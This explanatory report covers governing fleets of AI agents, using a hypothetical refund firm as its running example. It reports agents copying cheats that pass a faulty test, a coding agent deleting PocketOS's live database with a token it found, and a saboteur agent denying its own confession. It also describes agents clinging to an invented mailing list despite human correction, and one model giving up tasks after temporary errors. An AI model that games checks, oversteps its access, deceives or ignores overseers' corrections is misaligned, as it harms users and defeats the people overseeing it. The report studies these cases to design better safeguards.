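Two explanations for the copying are plausible, and both are probably partly right. Acceptance may act as permission, which would explain why the label made such a difference and why agents often mentioned it in their reasoning. The record also showed agents how to pass the faulty test, which no honest solution could do. That would explain why they copied even rejected cheats. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

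Warnings worked best before a cheat was labelled accepted. When an honest agent posted a message in the team chat naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one labelled accepted. In teams with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two. A note above the honest agent's code in the shared record had almost no effect.

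Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Every network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, and no submission carried a label. Over three further rounds, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% where the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% where they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

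The habit was less durable than these figures suggest. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem, possibly because nothing had marked the earlier cheats as accepted.

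The cheating rates in Vaid's experiments show how much damage a faulty check can do when agents can see what it accepts. They don't measure how often cheating spreads in ordinary business, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and every task was a programming problem that agents could not pass honestly.

### How far the comparison with Challenger holds

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how people come to accept deviations. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after a seal in one of its booster rockets failed, killing all seven people on board. Engineers had found damage to such seals on flights since 1981. Each time, they analysed the damage and judged the risk of flying again acceptable, and each safe return seemed to support that judgement. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account,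 those involved mostly followed their organisation's procedures and did not think they were doing anything wrong.

Among Vaid's agents, as among those engineers, officially accepting a deviation changed what others treated as normal. This suggests that a firm should be careful about what it records as approved, even when a deviation seems harmless.

The rest of the comparison is weaker. The engineers changed their standard over years, using evidence about damage and safe flights, whereas many of the agents changed theirs after a single label. The agents' instructions still prohibited the cheat, and they had no evidence that it was safe. Agents also copied rejected cheats, which is hard to explain as normalization but could be explained by the cheats giving them a ready-made method. And the norm at NASA survived changes of staff, while the agents' habit mostly disappeared when a fresh agent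 took over.

The moving baseline in Helm and colleagues' simulation matches Vaughan's account more closely. Each small departure is accepted, becomes part of the record of normal behaviour and makes the next one look smaller, even if no agent copies another.

The refund firm could face both problems if its payment system rejected forms with an empty delivery date. Under the objective, agents must leave unknown fields empty, so an agent that complied could not issue a refund for a parcel that never arrived. One instance might enter today's date, and the others might find its form among the accepted cases. The firm should let the form accept "not delivered" and keep invented dates out of the examples its agents can read. If it allows an exception in the meantime, it should set an end date and have a person decide whether to renew the exception.

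## Choosing the agents' tools and limits

The refund agents' objective includes an instruction not to change order or delivery records. An agent that misreads or ignores the instruction can still change a record if it has a tool for doing so. If the firm gives it read-only access, it can't change the records, and nobody has to set a threshold for suspicious changes. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) similarly points out that an agent can't misuse a credential that nobody issued, however capable the agent becomes.

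### Which tools, and how much each can do

The usual rule for granting access is least privilege, which means that a program should have only the access it needs to do its job. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the rule in 1975. The access a program needs depends on the task, and *SkillScope* (2026) notes that the same action can be legitimate in one task and excessive in another.

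Organisations rarely limit access to what a task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in which 99.8% had more access than they needed. Companies grant employees permissions by job role because reissuing them for every new task would be impractical. Agents receive their tasks as text that software can read, which makes it more practical to set permissions for each task.

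A firm can restrict how agents use their tools as well as which tools they have. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) considers limits on when an agent can use a tool, what it can enter, how much data the tool returns and what the agent can pass on to a sub-agent. Restricting what an agent can enter is especially useful for payments. If the refund firm's payment tool accepts only an order number and an amount, and always pays the card used for that order, a fraudster who tricks the agent still can't redirect the money. Limits on returned data matter because an agent with only read access can still disclose whatever it reads.

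If agents have every tool, asking them to use the weakest one that works may not be enough. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 11 models choose tools in 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could complete it. For example, an agent could change an employee's manager through the personnel system or by writing directly to the database. Ordinary tools sometimes failed with a temporary error. Six of the models used a powerful tool in over 30% of tasks while an ordinary one was still untried. GPT-5.2 did so in 5 tasks before any tool had failed, in 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

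In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks with a label on each tool showing how powerful it was. For one large model, Qwen3.5-397B, premature use of powerful tools fell from 38% of tasks to 19%, and to 3% when the prompt also included a least-privilege instruction. Even with both the labels and the instruction, the model used a powerful tool at some point in 39% of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used one, but without extra instructions it usually gave up after the errors and left four tasks in five unfinished. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels complement enforcement but don't replace it. If an ordinary tool is enough, the safest choice is to leave the powerful one out.

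Some boundaries are hard to express as a list of tools. An agent that clears out old files has to be able to delete files, so its limits must specify whose files it may delete. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave deliberately vague requests of this kind to three coding products. In each product, a second model checks the agent's actions and can block them. The number of tasks, out of 128, that ended with changes outside the permitted scope was 13 for Claude Code, 54 for Codex and 24 for Qwen Code. The checkers had approved between 54% and 93% of the out-of-scope actions, and stronger models didn't judge them any better.

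The researchers then added a sentence to each request saying which environment, owner and part of the software the agent could touch. When the agents repeated the tasks, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action. But when the checkers reviewed the original actions again with the sentence added, they still approved 8% to 26% of the out-of-scope ones, so the sentence was no substitute for a hard limit. The sentence was also complete and correct because it came from the answer key, while a busy manager writing one might leave something out.

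### Credentials, money and time

Reid and colleagues recommend giving each agent its own identity, linked to a named person who is accountable for it. If the refund firm's forty instances shared one credential (a password, key or token that gives a program access to a system), the firm would struggle to tell which instance had paid the wrong customer, and it couldn't cut that instance off without stopping the other 39. Lending an agent an employee's login is no better, because the agent can then do everything that employee can.

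A spending limit needs to cover a period short enough that losing the full amount would be bearable. On an average day, an instance pays 225 refunds of $60, a total of $13,500, or about $560 an hour. With only a daily limit of $18,000, a faulty instance could pay out the whole sum in a few minutes. An hourly limit of $1,500 leaves room for busy periods and gives people time to react. As with tolerances, the group needs its own limit, perhaps $45,000 an hour, twice the group's average.

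Credentials should expire too. An instance takes just under six minutes per request on average, so a credential that lasts 15 minutes is long enough for most requests, and anyone who finds it the next day can't use it.

### When agents start other agents

An agent that starts a sub-agent should pass on only the authority the smaller task requires. Under the rules in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a sub-agent's permissions, scope, budget and expiry time can't exceed those of the agent that started it. The combined budgets of sub-agents running at the same time must also fit within what their parent has left. A coordinator with $100 left could give four sub-agents $25 each, but not $100 each. A sub-agent that needs more authority has to get it from an independent source.

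*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports that sub-agents inherited their parent's permissions in tests of three coding tools. In a refund system built like that, an agent started only to summarise a complaint could also issue refunds if its parent could.

Agents can also get around their limits through ordinary requests. Reid and colleagues describe a failure called the confused deputy, in which an agent that lacks permission for an action asks an agent that has permission to do it, and the second agent assumes the request is legitimate. They recommend checking authorisation at every privileged action. The refund firm's payment software should therefore check for a recorded approval before paying, even if another agent says the customer is entitled to the money.

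The firm must also limit how many agents can be running. A limit on the length of the chain doesn't solve this by itself. If every agent can start five others and the chain can go three levels deep, one coordinator can start

5 + 25 + 125 = 155

further agents. *Bounded Agents* (2026) combines a limit on depth with ceilings on computing cost and irreversible effects, all of which can only shrink along the chain. Reid and colleagues suggest a cap on the number of sub-agents running at once.

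If someone stops a coordinator, its sub-agents should stop too, or they may carry on unsupervised. Reid and colleagues recommend that the coordinator pass on the shutdown signal, but this may fail. *Ring-0 by Default* found that a process could keep running after a tool had reported it stopped. As a further safeguard, the system in *AGENTCAP* (2026) checks every link in the chain of authority, so withdrawing the coordinator's credential also invalidates those it passed on. Expiry times limit access even if no signal reaches a sub-agent. If credentials last 15 minutes and only a running coordinator can renew them, an abandoned sub-agent loses access within 15 minutes.

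### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings. Crane, the company's founder, gave his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* while the data was still missing. Abdelwahab responded for Railway, which hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Aquino (2026), who later interviewed Crane, dates the deletion to 24 April in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*.

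People had made the important choices earlier. PocketOS had created a token for adding and removing web domains, but the token gave full access to its Railway account, including the power to delete data. Crane says nothing warned him about this. The token was in a file the agent could read. Railway's dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API, the interface that programs use, deleted data immediately, without confirmation. According to Crane, Railway also kept the backups in the same volume, or storage unit, as the data.

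The agent was working on a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential problem. It decided to fix it by deleting a volume, searched for a token, found the one for domains and used it to send the command. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but only as text. The newest backup Crane could recover was three months old, and the next morning customers whose bookings had disappeared were arriving at rental firms. When he asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. That is weak evidence of what caused the action, because a model can produce a plausible explanation afterwards.

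Leib (2026) reported on 30 April, in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, that Railway had later recovered the data. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted. Abdelwahab replied that customers could restrict a token to one project or environment, though he admitted that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious. These options mainly limit where a token works, whereas Crane also wanted to limit what it could do. A token for managing the live service's domains would probably have needed access to the live environment anyway. In *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, a customer called dimau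 later asked for a read-only token, and another user replied that Railway had none.

Applying the 48-hour undo period to the API and the backups would most clearly have prevented the loss. An undo period works whichever token the agent finds, as long as someone notices in time, and Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. His customers' systems might still have gone down for a while. A token that worked only for domains would have stopped this agent, but not one whose token was meant to allow deletion. A confirmation step would have helped only if the agent couldn't complete it by itself. Separate backups would have saved everything up to the latest copy.

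Railway made the change within days. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that customers could undo API deletions for 48 hours, and Abdelwahab says the company also delayed the deletion of backups. The new rule has a small drawback. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), a customer who wanted an old volume removed learned that nobody could shorten the wait. This also makes the rule dependable, because an agent can't shorten the wait either.

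### Limits for robots

A robot can do harm just by being in the wrong place, so the hard limits for a swarm concern area, time, speed and battery. The limit on area is often a geofence, a boundary in the robot's software that it must not cross. It has to lie inside the real boundary, because a robot needs room to stop. A robot moving at speed *v*, which takes time *t* to react and then slows at a constant rate *a*, travels

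vt + v² / 2a

before it stops. A drone flying at 10 metres per second that reacts in one second and slows by 2 metres per second each second needs 35 metres. At half the speed it needs only about 11, so a lower speed limit lets people place the fence much closer to a road or a crowd.

The battery limit depends on how long the flight home takes. A drone 3 kilometres away that flies at 10 metres per second needs five minutes to return in still air, but ten against a headwind of 5 metres per second. If the battery lasts 30 minutes and the operator wants five in reserve, the drone should turn back after 20 minutes in still air, or 15 with the headwind. A time limit also ends a mission if nobody renews it. Proposals for regulating autonomous weapons include similar limits on area and duration.

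Operators also have to decide in advance what happens when communication fails, because they can't send a command then. Many drones return to their starting point by default. Their permission to continue lapses unless the operator's signal renews it, much like an expiring credential. In a swarm, one broken transmitter could send forty drones to the same spot at once, so each needs its own height and landing place. Ground robots can stop instead, but in Bjerknes and Winfield's experiments, a robot that stopped moving while its signals still worked could hold back the others.

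### What restrictions cost

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how much less work agents complete under tighter security. They ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first without restrictions and then under rules based on those of large organisations. The strictest rules removed administrator rights, limited internet access to an approved list and prevented changes to most of the file system. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the rules forbade.

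A single restriction can account for most of the drop in agents' success rate. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 71.9% of the tasks without restrictions, 56.6% without administrator rights and 53.9% under the strictest rules. It therefore makes sense to test restrictions one at a time. Nobody had told the agents the rules, and they discovered each one through an error. Most of the additional failures under restrictions were wrong solutions or timeouts, and agents seldom stopped early. Telling them the limits in advance might have helped, but Davidovich and colleagues didn't test this.

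Restrictions can also lead staff to work around them. Someone who can't finish a job with a narrow token may create a broad one and leave it in a file for next time. Even without a deadline, people tend to take the easiest option, and Abdelwahab says the easiest one at Railway produced a token with too much access. The best remedy is probably to make the narrow token the easiest to get. Models can't yet reliably set the permissions instead. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites evidence that leading models both withhold access a task needs and grant access it doesn't.

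A third drawback is more requests for approval. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of the prompts may have been unnecessary, or users may have stopped reading them, a problem researchers call approval fatigue.

Cursor tries to reduce such prompts with an automatic reviewer, a small model that checks actions not covered by other rules. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that about 7% of chats involve at least one interruption, and that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. When the reviewer blocks an action, it sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can often find a safer way without involving the user.

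These are a vendor's figures about its own product, and the 4% covers only the small share of actions that reach the reviewer. More importantly, neither figure measures how many harmful actions the reviewer let through. The checkers that Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested missed most out-of-scope actions, so a low rate of interruptions may be convenient but unsafe.

### Permissions for the refund agents

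If an instance had one credential for all five steps, it could make payments while still reading a stranger's message. The firm can instead issue a separate credential for each step, which expires when the step ends or after 15 minutes. An instance that read a fraudster's instructions at intake may still follow them at payment, so the payment tool has the tightest limits.

No instance can start further agents, since no step requires it. The lead agent can read all the day's decisions and hold a payment but cannot make one. A fraudster who tricked it could get a bad payment through or delay good ones, but couldn't create a new payment.

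The firm also holds approved refunds for 24 hours before paying them, so the lead has time to find the 80 claims for parcels to one address. Honest customers wait a day longer, which is acceptable because the objective puts correct decisions ahead of speed.

| Step | Can read | Can change | Hard limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | The customer's message, order and delivery records | The request form | Ten searches per request |
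| Identity | Contact details for that order | The identity result | Confirmation codes go only to the contact details on the order |
| Policy | The request form and refund rules | The policy decision | No access to card details |
| Fraud | Past claims from the same account or address | A fraud warning | No access to names or card details |
| Payment | The approved form and the price paid | The queue of refunds | Original card only; never more than the price paid; $500 per refund; $1,500 an hour per instance and $45,000 for the group |

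## Deciding which failures interrupt the work

Hard limits cap what the refund agents can lose, but the firm must still decide what happens when an agent reaches one. Once an instance has paid out $1,500 in an hour, the payment software rejects its next refund. The cause could be a busy hour, a fraudster or a software fault. The agent could try again later, ask a person, or work on requests that need no payment, and the firm could pause that instance or all forty. Staff may have only minutes to choose during a failure, so it makes sense to decide beforehand how to respond to each kind.

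### Sorting failures

Engineers often use failure mode and effects analysis, a method that the US military introduced in the 1940s. A team lists the ways a product could fail and rates each from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it happens and how hard it is to detect. Traditionally, the team multiplies the ratings and addresses the failure with the highest score first. Multiplying can rank a severe failure below a minor one. A rare, easily detected fault that kills someone might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while a frequent nuisance scores 4 × 5 × 5 = 100. A handbook that American and German car industry groups published in 2019 dropped the multiplication and gave severity the most weight.

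With a group of agents, the firm also has to consider whether it can undo the harm and how fast the failure can spread. It could take each failure through these questions and use the first response that fits:

1. Would one case do severe or permanent harm? Block the action until a person approves it. If the harm has already happened, stop every agent that could repeat it.
2. Could the failure spread, or repeat, faster than a person can respond? Pause the agent at fault, or stop the affected work in every agent that shares the cause.
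3. Would ordinary checks miss it later? Hold the case and ask a person now, even if the harm looks small.
4. Is the failure likely to clear up by itself? Retry a fixed number of times.
5. Can the agents do useful work without the broken part? Continue with reduced functions.
6. If none of these applies, log the failure and carry on.

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, point out that an action's reversibility doesn't depend on who authorised it. A manager's signature doesn't make a payment easier to recover. They separate changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts and pending records, from those that are hard to undo, such as payments. The refund firm's 24-hour hold keeps each approved refund easy to undo for a day, so a failure found in that time needs a milder response.

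| Failure | Harm from one case | Can the firm undo it? | How far it could spread | Would checks find it later? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A note is missing from a record | Very small | Yes | One request | Yes | Log it |
| An order search times out | Short delay | Yes | One request | Yes | Retry three times |
| The email service is down | Late reply | Yes | All instances | Yes | Keep deciding requests and send the replies later |
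| Two refund rules conflict | About $60 | Until payment | Similar requests | Probably not | Hold the request and ask a person |
| One instance approves everything | About $60 | Until payment | One instance | Yes | Pause the instance and hold its payments |
| Refunds go out twice | About $60 | Rarely | All instances | Perhaps weeks later | Stop all payments |
| A customer's data reaches a stranger | Severe | No | Possibly all instances | Probably not | Stop the group |

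The firm's spending limits might not catch the duplicate refunds. The group pays out an average of $22,500 an hour, so sending every refund twice would bring the total to $45,000, which only just reaches the group's limit. Each instance would pay about $1,125, well below its own limit of $1,500. On a quiet night the faulty payments could continue until morning, costing up to $180,000 in eight hours. Software that compares payments sent with refunds approved would detect the fault at the first duplicate.

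### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The trading firm Knight Capital had no such comparison on 1 August 2012, when a fault in its order-routing software cost it over $460 million. The SEC, the US markets regulator, described the fault in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. A technician had missed one of the router's eight servers when installing new code. New orders activated old code on that server. The old code no longer tracked how many shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders after it had bought or sold everything the customer wanted.

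In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

Knight had time to prevent this. Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails about the error to a group of staff. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

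After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. If the unwanted $6.65 billion had built up evenly there, it would have grown by about $2.5 million a second, passing the limit in under a second. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router, so they searched for the cause while it kept sending orders. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then developed the same fault.

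Knight did have some automatic rules. One capped the price of an order, but it didn't apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. Another could shut down certain strategies in one trading group when they passed their profit and loss limits. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks accidentally traded on test data. According to the SEC, Knight fixed the system involved but didn't consider whether it could stop mistaken orders from other systems.

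The refund firm should connect each important limit to an automatic stop, and staff should halt the payments before looking for the cause. Each alert also needs a named recipient, a deadline for responding and a consequence if nobody responds. For example, software could suspend payments if nobody acknowledges a payment alert within five minutes.

### Rules, agents and people

Software can interrupt the work under a fixed rule, an agent can decide to stop, or a person watching can step in.

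| Trigger | Most useful for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Known dangers that software can measure | Failures nobody foresaw, and cases outside the rule's scope |
| Agent's judgment | Ambiguous or contradictory information | Mistakes the agent hasn't noticed, or shares with the others |
| Person watching | Unfamiliar patterns and changes of purpose | Fast failures, and anything the screen doesn't show |

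Safin and Balta recommend a fixed checkpoint, where the work always pauses, if people know in advance that a step needs review. They recommend letting the agent decide whether to pause when its reliability is uneven and nobody can specify beforehand which cases need a person. The refund firm could set a rule that sends every refund above $500 to a person, but it would struggle to write one for a customer who wants to return half of a gift that someone else has already exchanged.

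Agents don't always ask when they should, and some models are much better at it than others. When agents in Vaid's experiments could see a cheat that had been accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test, as its instructions required, while GPT-5.6 Luna usually copied the cheat. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database guessed when it should have asked. Other agents stop too soon, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did after temporary tool errors. These examples come from difficult or artificial situations, so they don't show how often a refund agent would ask at the right moment.

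Agents can also withdraw a justified alarm. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes a game in which some agents were secret saboteurs. One saboteur accidentally confessed in the group chat, and another agent reported it. The saboteur denied having said anything. The agent that raised the alarm then apologised for spreading unverified information, although a third agent had already produced the timestamped logs. A firm can guard against this by sending alarms straight to a person and not letting agents cancel them.

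A person can intervene only if the firm has arranged for someone to see the problem. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes how a group of OpenAI's agents attacked another company in 2026 during tests that OpenAI ran with monitoring switched off.

### A search for a list that never existed

In the AI Village, a public experiment that began in 2025, agents with their own computers share a group chat and work towards long-term goals. Four of them spent several weeks organising an event for 100 people. AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* describes how one agent, running on OpenAI's o3, invented a 93-person mailing list and told another agent to look it up, and the other agent created an empty file with a suitable name. All four then searched for the missing contacts for four days. At about two hours of work a day, the search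 could have used up to 32 hours of agent time.

The agents kept looking for the list even though people repeatedly told them it had never existed. In AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline of the project, an organiser suggests that one agent made up the lost sign-ups and the others recorded them in memory. Each agent could therefore find apparent confirmation in what the others had written. Kozobarich describes what may be the same incident, in which agents took the human correction as gaslighting. In a later history of the Village, an agent praised the group for trusting "their collective experience over official pronouncements".

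The organisers had more success with a direct instruction. The agents had also spent weeks looking for a venue, and when the organisers told them to drop the search and pick a park, o3 chose one immediately. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that anyone who wants to end a pointless task should cancel it as well as correct the facts. The firm should also delete the false record, or the agents may find it again the next day.

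No single search for the list did any harm, so a rule based on severity would have let all of them continue. A limit on fruitless effort would have worked better. The refund agents' objective already requires them to stop and ask after ten searches. Searches should be counted per request, not per agent, or forty instances could make 400 searches for one order that doesn't exist before anyone had to ask.

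The agents in the mailing-list episode ran on models from 2025, and newer models may invent fewer files. But a correction also failed in the saboteur game, which used later models. The agents voted out a player because of a technical failure. When an administrator explained that the failure was genuine, they acknowledged this and let the vote stand.

### How much to stop

When something triggers an interruption, the firm has to decide which agents and functions to interrupt. It should interrupt all those exposed to the cause of the failure. The firm can pause a crashed instance alone, but a misleading sentence in the shared prompt affects all forty agents.

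Waymo's driverless cars show how this works with a large fleet. On 18 May 2026, seven of them drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company's safety committee restricted freeway driving the next day. The seven cars were under 0.2% of the 3,871 that could drive on freeways, but all 3,871 had the defect, according to Waymo's filing with the US road safety regulator (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Pausing only the seven would have left the same fault in the rest. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways from 25 June.

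Waymo had to stop again in November. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of a freeway near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the state restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November because earlier corrections hadn't prevented such incidents. The order applied only in California, but Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in every US market where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

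Waymo kept its cars running on city streets but removed one function from the whole fleet. This caused much less disruption than stopping every car and covered far more of the risk than stopping only the cars involved. Similarly, the refund firm could stop all forty instances from issuing payments while they continue to collect information from customers.

A type of error, not the amount of harm, halted the freeway rides in November. Waymo says the Burlingame incident caused no collisions or injuries, and that its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. If the only rule had been to stop when the crash rate exceeded that of human drivers, the rides would have continued.

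A group of agents also needs a standard for restarting. On 30 November, Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Waymo's June repair evidently wasn't enough, and before the cars return to service, California now wants proof that they reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The refund firm could require a person to identify the cause of a failure, rerun the failed cases and restart a few instances before the others.

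Waymo could stop the whole fleet because it controlled every car. Reid and colleagues warn that an organisation loses this control once its agents work with other organisations' agents. If the refund agents negotiated with agents from courier companies, the firm could withdraw its own forty agents but would need an agreement with the couriers to stop the rest.

### Circuit breakers in stock markets

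Stock exchanges can halt trading by people they don't employ, and they publish the thresholds for doing so in advance. US exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day in October 1987. Under current rules, trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. It pauses for another 15 minutes at 13% and ends for the day at 20%. The 15-minute pauses don't apply near the end of the day. Traders can prepare for a halt because the thresholds are public, and no official has to judge under pressure whether a fall is bad enough to stop trading.

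These halts occurred on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and financial firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. That is hard to confirm because nobody can observe how those days would have gone without a halt. The index still finished 12% down on one of them, 16 March.

China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute pause when prices fell 5% and a halt for the rest of the day when they fell 7%. The system closed the market on two of its first four days. The second time, prices fell from the lower threshold to the higher one within minutes of trading resuming. The regulator then suspended the system. Many economists blamed a magnet effect, in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it and so bring it closer. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen and three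 other economists, uses a mathematical model to show that a halt rule can increase both volatility and the chance of reaching the threshold. The American working group found little sign of a magnet effect in March 2020. One possible reason is that the American thresholds are six percentage points apart, which leaves more room after a pause than China's two.

Agents may react similarly to a published limit, rushing to send their payments before the group reaches $45,000 an hour. The firm can avoid this by telling the agents what to do during a stop without giving them the exact threshold. Staff should know both the procedure and the threshold. The firm could also set a lower threshold that slows payments, far enough below the full stop to give someone time to investigate.

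A threshold on a total can also miss errors in opposite directions, because they cancel out. Knight's unwanted purchases and short sales differed by only about $350 million, so they were unlikely to move a broad index by 7%. If a fault led the refund agents to pay 300 invalid claims and refuse 300 valid ones, they would still approve 9,000 requests that day. The firm would have to check a sample of decisions to find the problem.

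### Safe states and unanswered questions

Stopping can itself cause harm. A drone falls if its motors lose power in the air. A heavy drum in a factory stops sooner if its motor brakes it than if it loses power and coasts. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, therefore distinguishes between removing power immediately and using power to stop the machine before removing it. Designers have to choose a safe state, a condition in which the system can wait without causing further harm, and work out how to reach it.

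Some safe states are temporary. A drone can hover while it waits for an operator's answer, but only until its battery has just enough charge left for the flight home and a reserve. With 20 minutes of battery left, a five-minute flight home and five minutes in reserve, it can wait ten minutes. It then has to return without an answer, or land nearby if the route home isn't safe.

The main danger in stopping the refund agents is a half-finished transaction. If the firm stops an instance after the payment system has sent $60 but before the instance has recorded it, another instance may see the request as unpaid when work resumes and pay it again. The firm can prevent this by giving every refund a unique number and having the payment system reject any number it has already used. It can also let instances finish their current step, which takes a little over a minute on average. If the fault is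 in payment itself, the firm should freeze the payment queue immediately and let only the other steps finish.

While the group is stopped, the firm can still accept requests and tell customers to expect a delay. About 417 new requests arrive every hour, so an eight-hour stop creates a backlog of more than 3,300. If the agents can work 20% faster than requests arrive, clearing it takes

8 hours / 0.2 = 40 hours

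A false alarm that stops the whole group therefore delays customers by about two days, which is a good reason to pause a single instance or function when that is enough.

Most escalations concern one request, which the agent can set aside while it takes the next. The firm still needs a default for when nobody answers. If the action needs a person's approval, it doesn't happen until someone answers, but if a person can only veto it, it goes ahead. The firm should choose between these rules by considering which mistake it can correct more easily. It can pay a refund late, but it can rarely recover money from a fraudster, so an unanswered refund request should stay unpaid. Refusing it automatically would be unfair to honest customers, so the request could instead pass to a second reviewer after four hours and to a manager the next morning.

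Paying by default would also give fraudsters a reason to overload the reviewers. If 1,000 doubtful claims arrived in one day, the three reviewers could decide at most 240. The other 760 would be paid once the time ran out, costing up to $45,600.

An answer can also come too late to act on safely. If a reviewer approves a refund two days after the agent asked, the customer may already have recovered the money through the card company. The agent should read the order again before acting. It will also need a new credential, because the old one expired after 15 minutes.

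## Calculating the escalation threshold

A review takes about six minutes, which costs the refund firm $5 if a reviewer's time is worth $50 an hour. The average wrong decision involves $60. The firm should escalate a request when it expects the review to save more than $5. The saving depends on how likely the agent is to be wrong, how much the mistake would cost and how often reviewers catch such mistakes.

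### The basic rule

Engineers met this problem in early pattern-recognition systems, which could reject an unclear input instead of guessing. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, derived the best rule for when to reject. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains that the aim is to minimise the combined loss from errors and rejections. The system should reject an input when the chance of an error exceeds the loss from a rejection divided by the loss from an error.

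That version assumes that whoever takes over a rejected case gets it right. Human reviewers miss some errors, so the refund firm needs four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the agent's decision is wrong
- *L*, the loss if a wrong decision goes through
- *d*, the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer corrects
- *c*, the cost of a review

If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is pL. If a reviewer checks the decision, the firm pays c and still suffers the loss when the reviewer misses an error, so the expected cost is c + p(1 − d)L. Escalating is cheaper when

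p × L × d > c

Suppose reviewers correct 70% of the wrong decisions they see, a share the firm can measure with seeded errors. A $60 refund is then worth reviewing when the risk of error is above 5 / (60 × 0.7), or about 12%. For a $2,000 refund, the threshold is about 0.36%. A refund of less than about $7 is never worth reviewing, because even if the decision were certain to be wrong, the $5 review would cost more than it saved on average.

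The loss can be larger than the refund. If a wrongly refused customer leaves and the firm loses $150 of future profit, the threshold for that refusal drops to 4.8%. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) estimated costs this way for content moderation, in which AI models and people decide which posts break a platform's rules. They multiplied review time by hourly pay, and estimated the cost of an error from the customers who would leave because of it. A review cost about 64% as much as an error, so even a perfect reviewer would be worth consulting only when the risk of error exceeded about 64%. Because these costs differ between businesses, a firm can't simply copy another's threshold.

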